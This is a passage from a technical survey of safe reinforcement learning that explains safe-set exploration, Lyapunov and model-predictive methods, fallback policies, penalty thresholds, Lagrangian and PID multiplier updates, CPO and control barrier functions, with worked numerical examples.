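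CoLSAFE-MDP keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic safe set X⁻ contains the states that meet the three conditions above under the lower confidence bound l, and the agent may enter only these. The optimistic safe set X⁺ uses the upper bound u instead, so it contains every state that might still be safe, reachable and returnable. The agent stops considering states outside X⁺. It explores by collecting readings inside X⁻ that add states from X⁺ to X⁻. The most useful places to collect them are the expanders, the states in X⁻ from which one action would lead to a state in X⁺ but not yet in X⁻.

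The bounds come from the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby readings:

ĝ(s) = Σ K(‖s − s_τ‖/λ) y_τ / Σ K(‖s − s_τ‖/λ)

Here y_τ is the reading at state s_τ, λ is a distance called the bandwidth, and the weight K is zero for readings farther away than λ. The experiments used a box kernel, which gives every reading within λ the same weight. For N such readings, the estimate is within

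Lλ + σ₀ (√(1 + N)/N) √(2 ln(2|S|√(1 + N)/δ))

of the true value, where σ₀ measures the noise and |S| is now the total number of states. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every state and every time step at once.

More readings shrink the second term but leave Lλ unchanged. Readings taken at distance λ from s can differ from g(s) by as much as Lλ, and if they all differ in the same direction, averaging does not cancel the differences. The table gives the error bound for the values in the paper's synthetic experiment: L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ₀ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 400 states.

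| Readings within λ | Fixed term Lλ | Noise term | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.253 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.062 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.086 |

If the average equals the true value, a state's value must therefore exceed the threshold by more than 0.16 before the state can certify another one unit away. Half of this margin covers the fixed term, and the other half covers the possible drop in g over that distance. A smaller λ lowers the fixed term but leaves fewer readings to average. As future improvements, Murali and colleagues suggest adapting λ or using a separate Lipschitz constant for each region.

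The estimator takes little compute because the agent knows all the states in advance. For each state, it stores running totals of the weighted readings, the weights and the squared weights. A new reading changes the totals only at states within λ, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of readings.

In its first phase, the algorithm ignores reward. The agent goes to the expander with the widest confidence interval, or to the most uncertain state in X⁻ if there are no expanders, and takes readings on the way. The phase ends when no interval in X⁻ is wider than 2β̄. The user chooses the accuracy β̄, which must be greater than Lλ. In the second phase, the agent plans for reward inside X⁻. It assumes each state's reward equals its upper confidence bound, which encourages it to visit states whose reward it knows poorly.

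Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never violates the limit in either phase. They also prove that the first phase is finite and that the final policy's value is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the value of the best policy confined to the safe region. The bound on value is loose with their settings. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and β̄ must exceed 0.08, so the permitted loss is more than 16, compared with a maximum possible value of 100 if rewards run from 0 to 1.

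Murali and colleagues' Mars test used a 40 by 40 grid of real terrain with a slope limit of 29 degrees, which made about a sixth of the cells unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time with no violations. SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds and had one violation, although it used a rule that can stop exploration early. The speed difference matches the theory's prediction, but one violation is too little to rank the two methods on safety. CoLSAFE-MDP's final policy also earned a higher mean reward, 0.98 against 0.57, which Murali and colleagues attribute to a larger certified area. That explanation is doubtful as it stands, because they report more certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP than the grid has cells.

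The estimator that requires less computation also needs more iterations, because its wider bounds expand the safe set more slowly. Each iteration requires a rover to drive more, so this estimator makes most sense when the rover's processor is the bottleneck.

### When the agent does not know what its actions do

It is plausible to assume known transitions on a map of one-metre squares, but not for a robot arm with unknown friction. The arm's route back to a safe state is then a prediction that may be wrong. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues addressed this problem with Lyapunov functions, a standard tool of control theory.

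A Lyapunov function v is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good candidate. If the policy lowers v from every state in the region v(x) ≤ c except the goal, a system that starts in the region never leaves it and eventually settles at the goal. The learner then needs to check only one step from each state, instead of searching for a return path of unknown length.

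The learner has an approximate model of the system and uses a Gaussian process to learn the model's error. For action u in state x, the two together predict the next state μ(x, u) with uncertainty σ(x, u). At the true next state, v is at most v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u), where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v. The region counts as safe if this bound is below v(x) at every state x in it. A computer can check only a grid of points, so the test adds a margin for the states in between.

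Suppose v is the distance from the goal. At distance 1, the model predicts that the policy will bring the system to distance 0.7, give or take 0.2. The worst case is 0.9, so the test succeeds. At distance 2, the prediction is 1.6, give or take 0.5. The worst case is 2.1, so the test fails. If the test succeeds everywhere up to distance 1, the learner can collect data there. Once those data have reduced the uncertainty at distance 2 to 0.3, the worst case becomes 1.9 and the test succeeds there too.

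Exploratory actions may move the system away from the goal, as long as the next state is certain to stay inside the region. From distance 0.5, for example, the learner may try an action that leads to a distance between 0.3 and 0.9, because the current policy can bring the system back from anywhere up to distance 1. In each round the learner improves the policy, computes the largest region that passes the test, tries the permitted action whose outcome is most uncertain, and updates the model. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated region always lies inside the true one and no exploratory action takes the system out of it.

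They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that falls if it tilts too far because the motor is too weak to push it back up. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the safe region had grown considerably, the neural network policy performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum had never fallen. The experiment again fixed β at 2. The theory also assumes that someone supplies the Lyapunov function and a starting policy that works near the goal, and checking a grid takes too much computation when the state has many dimensions. Wendl and colleagues add that the guarantees rely on manually resetting the system at every time step, which removes much of the difficulty of having to move between states to explore them.

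### Planning a way back at every step

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeMPC, which requires less knowledge of the whole state space. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again from the new state. SafeMPC accepts a plan only if it ends in a small region where a known fallback policy can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a self-driving car, this region could be the centre of the lane at low speed, with a simple controller to hold the car there.

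Because the model is uncertain, the controller predicts an ellipsoid of possible states instead of a single state. To predict the next ellipsoid, it passes the current one through a linear approximation of the model and enlarges the result to cover the Gaussian process's uncertainty and the approximation error. Every ellipsoid along the plan must lie within the safety limits, and the last must lie inside the fallback region. If the controller cannot find a new plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one and then switch to the fallback policy.

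This method aims to keep the whole run safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The ellipsoids grow with each step of prediction, so the learner can only go where it can guarantee a return within its planning horizon.

A plan for returning safely is seldom the best plan for the task. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the work by Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, has the controller plan two trajectories that share their first action. One pursues the task, using a rougher estimate of uncertainty, and the other shows that the system could still return safely after that action. In simulation, the return trajectory mattered for avoiding crashes and the task trajectory for solving the task.

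### Certifying whole policies

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) points out that such controllers take a lot of computation to run in real time and aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. The paper's algorithm, ActSafe, certifies policies instead of states. It learns a model of the dynamics and keeps a set of models that agree with the data to within the confidence bounds. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost is at most the budget d under the worst model in that set, which is a weaker kind of safety than SafeMPC's.

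ActSafe starts from at least one policy known to be safe and, like CoLSAFE-MDP, has two phases. In the first phase, it ignores the task and chooses the safe policy that is expected to pass through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. As the model improves, the worst plausible cost of other policies falls and more of them become safe to use. In the second phase, it maximises reward. As and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ every episode's policy stays within the cost budget, and that the algorithm finds a near-optimal policy among those it could reach from its initial safe policies. Their bound on the number of episodes contains the sixth power of the episode length, so it is less useful for predicting when the search will end than for proving that it does.

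ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole, which it modelled with Gaussian processes. A version that planned with the average model instead of the worst one did incur safety costs, but later earned more reward. For harder tasks in which a simulated robot learns from images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and allowed 200,000 steps of initial data collection without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. This is a significant concession, because the agent was not exploring safely during those steps. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than the alternatives did, though it still violated them sometimes.

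### SOOPER: explore until the fallback policy is needed

During ActSafe's first phase, the agent may perform the actual task arbitrarily badly. Wendl and colleagues avoid a separate exploration phase in SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL). The agent starts with a safe but mediocre fallback policy, usually trained in a simulator or on recorded data. In each episode, it follows its newer policy for as long as it could still switch to the fallback without exceeding the budget.

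To apply this rule, the agent needs to know how much the fallback policy might cost from any point onwards. Finding the worst plausible model for every state and action is intractable, so SOOPER uses a single average model and adds a charge for uncertainty:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λₚ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖)]

The sum is over a trajectory that starts with action a in state s and then follows the fallback policy. Here c is the cost at each step, σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and λₚ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. If λₚ is set as the theory prescribes, Q is at least the cumulative cost under the worst plausible model. As data accumulate, σ shrinks and the estimate becomes less pessimistic.

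At step t the agent has already incurred a discounted cost C. Its newer policy proposes action a, and the agent carries it out only if

C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d.

If the amount already used plus γᵗQ exceeds the budget, the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, and γᵗ is 0.8. An action with Q = 6 gives a total of 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 8.8, so the agent may take it. An action with Q = 8 gives 10.4, so the agent switches to the fallback policy.

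The safety proof relies on every check including the cost of switching to the fallback policy afterwards. When the agent takes an action, it has already verified that following it with the fallback policy would keep the expected cost within budget. If the next action fails the check, the agent switches to the fallback policy. The first step has no earlier check, but the fallback policy is assumed to be safe from the start. The first theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode. It assumes Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, and a fallback policy that meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

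Because the theorem limits only the expected cost, an individual run can still go over budget. Even a run within budget may include some unsafe steps if the budget is above zero.

SOOPER trains its newer policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no damage. Whenever the switching rule would call the fallback policy, the simulated episode ends, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would have earned from there. So the agent learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can do better safely. Ending episodes this way turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one that standard reinforcement learning can solve. A bonus for visiting uncertain states and actions makes the agent explore while it learns the task.

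The second theorem bounds regret, the total reward lost over N episodes, including those spent learning, compared with always using the best policy within the budget. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret grows no faster than Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ is the information capacity from SafeOpt's theorem, here for about N log N readings. The bound guarantees that the average loss per episode tends to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7).

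### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies for five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, and then changed the physics before SOOPER started learning. They compared it with SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also uses a fallback policy, and with two standard methods for constrained Markov decision processes, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. On all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within the budget and performed at least as well as any other method that did. The team generally estimated cost by averaging 128 runs, so the results match what the theorem guarantees but do not show how bad the worst runs were.

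Further tests support the main design choices. When simulated episodes did not end at the switch, the agent failed to learn to stay within the budget without help and kept incurring high costs. A fallback policy that only braked was safe, but the agent learned more slowly with it than with one that could already perform a similar task. SOOPER also stayed within budget when random disturbances of up to 0.25 altered actions that ranged from −1 to 1, even though these disturbances violate the theorem's assumption about noise.

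The hardware experiment used a small remote-controlled race car with a controller running at 60 Hz. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres despite delays in its steering, its throttle and the cameras tracking it. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the fallback policy while the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second experiment, SOOPER safely improved on a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

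When the toy car touches a tyre, it uses an amount of the budget equal to its kinetic energy, so a gentle bump uses little and a fast crash uses a lot. This is reasonable for tyres, but if the obstacles were people, an engineer would want a guarantee against any contact, which SOOPER does not provide.

All these experiments replaced the model in the theorems with an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data. SOOPER uses the networks' disagreement as its uncertainty σ. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable in practice, but the networks could all make the same wrong prediction, and the switch would then come too late. The race car experiment shows that the switching rule can work on fast hardware with an approximate measure of uncertainty, but not that the 1 − δ guarantee holds there.

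SOOPER also still needs resets. Each episode ends with the car back at a starting position, so unlike the Mars rover, it never has to return on its own. Wendl and colleagues list learning from one long trajectory without resets as an open problem, along with high-probability limits on particular states.

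## The case for penalties: putting a price on violations

A designer can penalize violations by subtracting a number p from the reward whenever one occurs, without changing the learning algorithm. The agent needs a signal that it has broken the limit, but no model, safe seed or Lipschitz constant, so the designer can use standard deep reinforcement learning. SOOPER, by contrast, needs a fallback policy, a model that predicts its own errors and several known constants before its agent starts acting. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue that designers should look for a better reward function before they add a separate cost function and budget, which can be just as hard to specify.

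A drawback of penalties is that the agent learns about violations by committing them. The case for penalties is therefore stronger when the goal is a safe final policy than when training itself must be safe.

### How large a penalty is large enough

If the penalty is too small, the agent can earn more reward by breaking the limit. Nangue Tasse and colleagues give an example in which the agent loses 1 point of reward with each step. It can walk to its goal in two steps or end the episode sooner in an unsafe state. If the penalty for the unsafe state is only 1, the policy with the highest reward goes straight to that state. Once the penalty is more than 2, the best policy walks to the goal.

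In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty exists for a broad class of systems. The system must be deterministic, and once it leaves the viability kernel, it must fail within a fixed number of steps whatever it does. Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold p* such that, for every penalty above p*, all optimal policies avoid failure from every state in the kernel and earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

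Larger penalties do no harm to optimality, because a policy that never fails never pays the penalty. Raising p leaves the value of such a policy unchanged and lowers the value of every state from which failure is inevitable. At some point leaving the kernel becomes worse than the worst way of staying in it. In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^T.

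R is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, so the first term is the most that a system outside the kernel can collect before it fails. R_out is the highest reward for an action that leaves the system outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest for one that keeps it inside. V_min is the lowest value of the best safe policy from any state in the kernel. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of a penalty that may arrive T steps late.

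Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst safe value is zero and γ = 0.9. If failure comes within 10 steps, the formula gives a threshold of (6.86 + 1.11)/0.349, or about 23. If failure can take up to 50 steps, the threshold is (9.95 + 1.11)/0.00515, or about 2,150. Almost all of this difference comes from the discounting rather than the rewards. With γ = 0.99, the two thresholds are only about 13 and 68.

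For the car from the first section, T follows from the braking time. The car needs 2.5 seconds to brake to a stop, so once a crash is unavoidable, it happens within 2.5 seconds. If the controller makes ten decisions per second, T is 25, and with γ = 0.9 a penalty of about 146 is enough.

These figures are sufficient, but a smaller penalty may also work. Engineers seldom know all the formula's inputs, but they can still use it to see what makes a penalty too weak. One cause is a long delay before failure, so it helps to penalise the earliest sign of inevitable failure instead of the crash. Another cause is a carelessly designed reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simplified satellite that had to reach a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When they rewarded it only for resting at the target, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded it for being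 near the target at any speed, a satellite on its way to a crash could collect reward as it passed, and the penalty had to be 111.

The theorem covers only the optimal policy, so it does not guarantee safety during learning. An agent that has never crashed has no data about the penalty, and its first crash does the same damage whether p is 23 or 2,150. Neural networks add another difficulty, because the proof relies on lowering the values outside the kernel without changing those inside, and a network uses the same parameters for both. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case, and warn that a very large one may lead to poor exploration or numerical problems.

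### Chance and deliberate randomness

When chance affects outcomes, the agent may be unable to rule out failure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. Their threshold depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends. The controllability C is, roughly, the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of avoiding unsafe states.

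The reasoning is short. By choosing the safer policy, the agent gives up at most D(R_max − R_min) in ordinary reward, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. It also lowers its expected penalty by at least C times p. The safer policy is therefore better whenever

p > D(R_max − R_min)/C.

With D = 20 and rewards between −1 and 0, the threshold is 20 if the agent has full control over whether it fails. If its choices change the probability of failure by only 5 percentage points, the threshold is 400.

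Calculating D and C requires the kind of model that penalties were supposed to make unnecessary, so ROSARL estimates the penalty during learning instead. It tracks the highest and lowest values that the agent has predicted or received, and sets the penalty for entering an unsafe state to the difference between them. This estimate assumes C = 1. If that is too optimistic, the penalty grows as the agent keeps failing, so the method relies partly on accidents to find the right penalty. A designer could start with a huge penalty instead, but in a small grid world with a lava pit, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slowed learning.

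Some algorithms also randomise on purpose. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method for training robots in simulation, rewards the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable. The temperature, α, sets the size of this bonus. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's long-run value. No action has probability zero, so no finite penalty makes this policy completely safe, as Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions*. Suppose the penalty makes an unsafe action 10 units worse than a safe one. At α = 1, the agent picks the unsafe action about once for every 22,000 times it picks the safe one. At α = 2, it does so about once for every 150 times, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature to keep unsafe actions equally rare.

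*Viability of Future Actions* also proves that, above a finite penalty, the most likely action in each viable state is safe. Engineers often deploy a policy that always takes this action. Rewarding randomness during training may even help this policy, because states near the boundary leave fewer safe actions, and an agent rewarded for varied actions tends to stay away from those states. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances to their actions, although the hopper sometimes did so by standing still. During training, however, the agent still draws its actions from the full distribution, including the unsafe ones.

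### From a fixed penalty to a budget

A fixed penalty can be very hard to tune. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot pursued the reward despite enormous costs, while with a weight of 5 it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

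A designer may find it easier to say how much cost is acceptable and let the algorithm find the weight. This turns the task into the constrained Markov decision process from the first section. Let J(π) and J_c(π) be the expected discounted totals of the reward r and the cost c under policy π. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost budget.

The Lagrangian replaces the constraint with a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost over budget:

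L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The penalty weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward r − λc. The Lagrangian can therefore turn any reinforcement learning algorithm into one that takes costs into account, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*.

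To find the right λ, consider a policy within budget. Its cost term is zero or negative, so L(π, λ) is at least J(π). The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of the best policy within budget, and the best multiplier is the one that makes this bound as low as possible. The derivative of L with respect to λ is d − J_c(π). A small step downhill gives the update

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

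where η is the step size. If the budget is 25, the policy costs 35 and η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.1. If the policy costs 15, λ falls by the same amount, but never below zero.

The lowest upper bound might lie above the true optimum, and the difference between them is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero here, a property called strong duality. Intuitively, this is because an agent can mix policies. If it tosses a coin before each episode to choose between two policies, its expected reward and cost lie halfway between those of the two policies, so the achievable combinations form a convex set. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that the constrained problem is no harder than the ordinary one, apart from finding the multiplier.

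For neural networks, however, the duality gap is only approximately zero, and Paternain and colleagues caution that strong duality does not mean an algorithm can always solve the problem. The gap can also reappear when the policy has to meet its budget under uncertain dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between two values, and the gap is zero only when the two values are equal.

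### When the right price allows the wrong policy

Even with no gap and the exact multiplier, the agent may end up with an unsafe policy. Massiani and colleagues show this in an example with one safe state and one failure state. From the safe state, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or leave for the failure state and earn a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and the expected discounted risk must not exceed 0.01.

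Let θ be the probability that the agent leaves. Treated as a single choice, leaving gives an expected discounted reward of 0.1θ and a risk of 0.1θ. The best policy within the limit therefore leaves with probability θ = 0.1. (If the agent can choose again after each stay, the answer is about 0.09, and the rest of the argument is the same.)

Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which the agent pays one step after the reward. The objective becomes

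0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

With p = 9, the objective is highest at θ = 1, so the agent always leaves and its risk is ten times the limit. With p = 11, it never leaves. Only p = 10 makes θ = 0.1 optimal, but at that penalty the objective is zero for every θ. Leaving every time is then as good as leaving one time in ten, so nothing in the penalised problem favours the safe answer. Strong duality guarantees that at least one solution of the penalised problem solves the original one, but not that the learner finds it.

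An adjustable multiplier does not remove this problem. If the learner always finds the best policy for the current multiplier, the agent leaves whenever the multiplier is below 10 and stays whenever it is above 10. Leaving puts the risk 0.09 above the limit and staying puts it 0.01 below, so the multiplier's increases and decreases cancel out when the agent leaves in about one round out of ten. The average risk over all rounds then meets the limit, but the policy used in about every tenth round exceeds it badly.

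If the permitted risk is zero, the designer no longer needs to find the exact penalty, since any penalty above 10 makes staying the only optimal choice. In deterministic systems, a fixed penalty is better suited to an absolute ban than to a small allowance, even though people usually associate penalties with tolerating some risk.

### Why the multiplier lags

Adjusting the multiplier during training also creates oscillations. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced these to the update rule, which makes the multiplier a running total of how far the agent has been above or below the constraint limit. Control engineers call this integral control, and it is known for reacting late.

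A toy calculation shows the cycle. The budget is 25, η is 0.1, the multiplier λ starts at 1, and the first policy has a cost of 35. Suppose the cost stays steady when λ is 1. For each unit of λ above 1, the next policy's cost is 10 lower than the current one's, and for each unit below 1 it is 10 higher. The last two columns of the table add a correction, which the next part of this section explains.

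| Round | Cost, standard update | λ | Cost, with proportional term | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 2 | 35 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 |
| 6 | 35 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 7 | 35 | 2 | 25 | 1 |

With the standard update, the cost is back within budget in round 2, but the multiplier is still at its peak and pushes the cost far below the budget. By the time the multiplier has fallen, the cost is rising again. The multiplier lags the cost by about a quarter of a cycle, the same lag that Stooke and colleagues saw in their experiments. The average cost over a full cycle is exactly 25, but two of every six policies are over budget.

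In practice, the right multiplier changes as the agent improves. In Achiam and colleagues' circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit under the standard update until about iteration 350. Then it learned to run, and its constraint cost rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a very high multiplier kept simpler robots within the limit, but it could reduce their reward substantially. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

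Computing the best multiplier exactly at each step would remove the delay, but a small change in cost could then move the penalty from zero to its maximum. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers a policy with a fixed cost c and a budget d. The multiplier λ that minimises λ(d − c) is zero if c is below d and the highest permitted value if c is above d. With a budget of 25, a cost of 24.9 would bring no penalty and a cost of 25.1 would bring the maximum.

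### Correcting the multiplier sooner

Stooke and colleagues borrowed PID control, which engineers use in everything from thermostats to robot joints. The letters stand for the three terms that make up the new multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − J_c,previous)).

I is the running total from the standard method, and the three K's are gains that the designer chooses. The proportional term, with gain K_P, reacts to the current excess and disappears once the cost returns to the budget. In the table, where K_P is 0.1, the multiplier jumps to 3 in the first round, drops to 0 when the cost falls below the budget, and settles at 1 from the third round on. Real costs would take longer to settle than in this unusually neat example. The standard method behaves mathematically like a weight on a spring, and the proportional term adds friction.

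The derivative term, with gain K_D, responds to rising costs. If the cost goes from 15 to 20 under a budget of 25, the other two terms still push the multiplier down, but the derivative term pushes it up before any violation occurs. It is zero when costs fall, so it never slows a recovery. The integral term is still needed to remove any persistent excess over the budget.

A designer could try to speed up the standard method by raising K_I. In Stooke and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, this reduced the oscillations, but it also made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the robots' rewards. The proportional term reduced the oscillations at moderate values of K_I while keeping rewards high. The right gains also depend on the units of the reward, since rewards ten times as large need a multiplier ten times as large. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost's influence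 on each update to match the reward's.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, object that PID adds settings to tune, has no theoretical guarantee and often does no better than the standard update. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues object that PID gains that work on one task rarely work on another. They propose active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), of which PID is a special case. ADRC treats everything other than the multiplier that affects the cost, including noise and the agent's own learning, as one unknown disturbance. An observer, a small set of equations that runs alongside training, estimates this disturbance from the measured costs, and the multiplier compensates for it.

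ADRC also replaces the fixed budget with a moving target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. Suppose the first policy has a cost of 100 that is initially steady, the budget is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1 per round. The target is then still about 80 after 10 rounds and 28 after 50. This avoids violent corrections early in training, but it allows violations by design, which defeats the purpose if each one could destroy the machine. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the method is stable if the observer reacts fast enough. The required speed depends on limits on how sharply the disturbance responds to the cost, so the theory needs something much like the smoothness constant that penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

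Augmented Lagrangian methods put the quick reaction into the policy's objective. They add a quadratic penalty, (ρ/2)(J_c − d)², to the usual linear one. While the policy's cost J_c exceeds the limit d, each extra unit of cost therefore adds a penalty of about λ + ρ(J_c − d). With λ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and an excess of 10, the penalty per unit is 2 immediately, and it returns to 1 when the excess is gone. This works much like the proportional term, but Stooke and colleagues note that the quadratic penalty also brings in the curvature of the cost function, which may weaken the damping.

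In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue that the correction for exceeding the budget should depend on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters, as well as on the size of the excess. Where it changes steeply, a small correction is enough to get back within budget and a large one may overshoot. CSPO therefore divides the extra penalty by the square of the cost's gradient. For the same excess, a gradient of 2 gives a correction 25 times as large as a gradient of 10. The extra penalty is zero within budget, so the constrained problem keeps the same solutions.

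Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the augmented Lagrangian for a stricter task, in which the agent must be safe from every starting state and not just on average. A single multiplier makes the agent too cautious in harmless states and too bold in dangerous ones, so they train a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. Such networks oscillate even more than single multipliers, since raising the multiplier in one state also raises it in similar states that may be harmless. The quadratic penalty dampens these oscillations, and the network learns from explicit target values instead of following the raw gradient. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the multipliers converge and the policies approach a safe optimum, but the proof does not cover violations during training.

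The method of Yu and colleagues, published in November 2026, smooths the multiplier's jump between zero and its maximum. Adding λ²/(2β) to the multiplier's objective makes the best multiplier rise gradually, as β(c − d) up to its cap, once the average cost c exceeds the budget d. But the multiplier would still be zero until the policy broke the limit. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second average cost, which gives more weight to the runs with the highest reward after penalties. The multiplier becomes positive when the sum of the two averages exceeds the budget. If every run costs the same, that happens at half the budget. Penalizing the agent before it reaches the limit could make it more cautious than it needs to be, and reaching the exact optimum requires a value of β that depends on the unknown optimal multiplier.

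### Limiting each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), by Achiam and colleagues, instead calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update, so it keeps no running total that could lag. It predicts how a small change in policy would affect the cost and rejects changes that would raise the cost above the limit.

The prediction uses the cost advantage A_c(s, a), which is how much more action a is expected to cost in state s than the current policy's usual choice. CPO looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward advantage that satisfies

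J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where π_k is the current policy. The average is over states that π_k visits and actions that π would take there. The agent can therefore estimate it from data it already has, without trying the new policy. The estimate is reliable only if the two policies visit similar states, so CPO also requires their average difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to stay below a small number δ. The policies that meet this condition form the trust region.

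If the current policy violates the constraint so badly that no policy in the trust region would satisfy it, CPO ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces cost. In the experiments, CPO also had a safety margin, which penalized states from which a learned model predicted that the robot might soon enter an unsafe one. This model is optional, but it shows that even a method built around costs can benefit from predicting unsafe states.

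CPO comes with a limit on how far a single update can overshoot:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state. Take δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the cost may exceed the budget by about 1.3. With γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 140, although an agent that pays 1 for every unsafe step could never run up a discounted cost of more than 100. For long tasks the bound can therefore be too loose to promise anything.

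Achiam and colleagues also derived a more cautious update that keeps every policy within budget, but they did not use it because its steps may be too small to be practical. It also requires the first policy to be within budget already, which amounts to requiring a safe seed.

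## The case for control barrier functions: correcting unsafe actions before they are taken

A penalty only changes what an agent does after it has experienced a violation. To prevent the first violation, an engineer can put a safety filter between the learner and the machine. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to a violation. Aaron Ames, Paulo Tabuada, Magnus Egerstedt and their colleagues base such filters on control barrier functions. These filters change the proposed action as little as safety requires. Engineers first used them with hand-designed controllers, but they work the same way when a learner proposes the actions, however badly trained it is. Someone still has to supply a function that describes the safe set and a model of how actions affect the machine.

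### The barrier condition

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. (In earlier sections h was a fixed threshold. Here it depends on the state, and a natural first candidate is the safety measurement minus its threshold.) The filter permits only actions that satisfy

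dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If every state in the set has at least one available action that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function.

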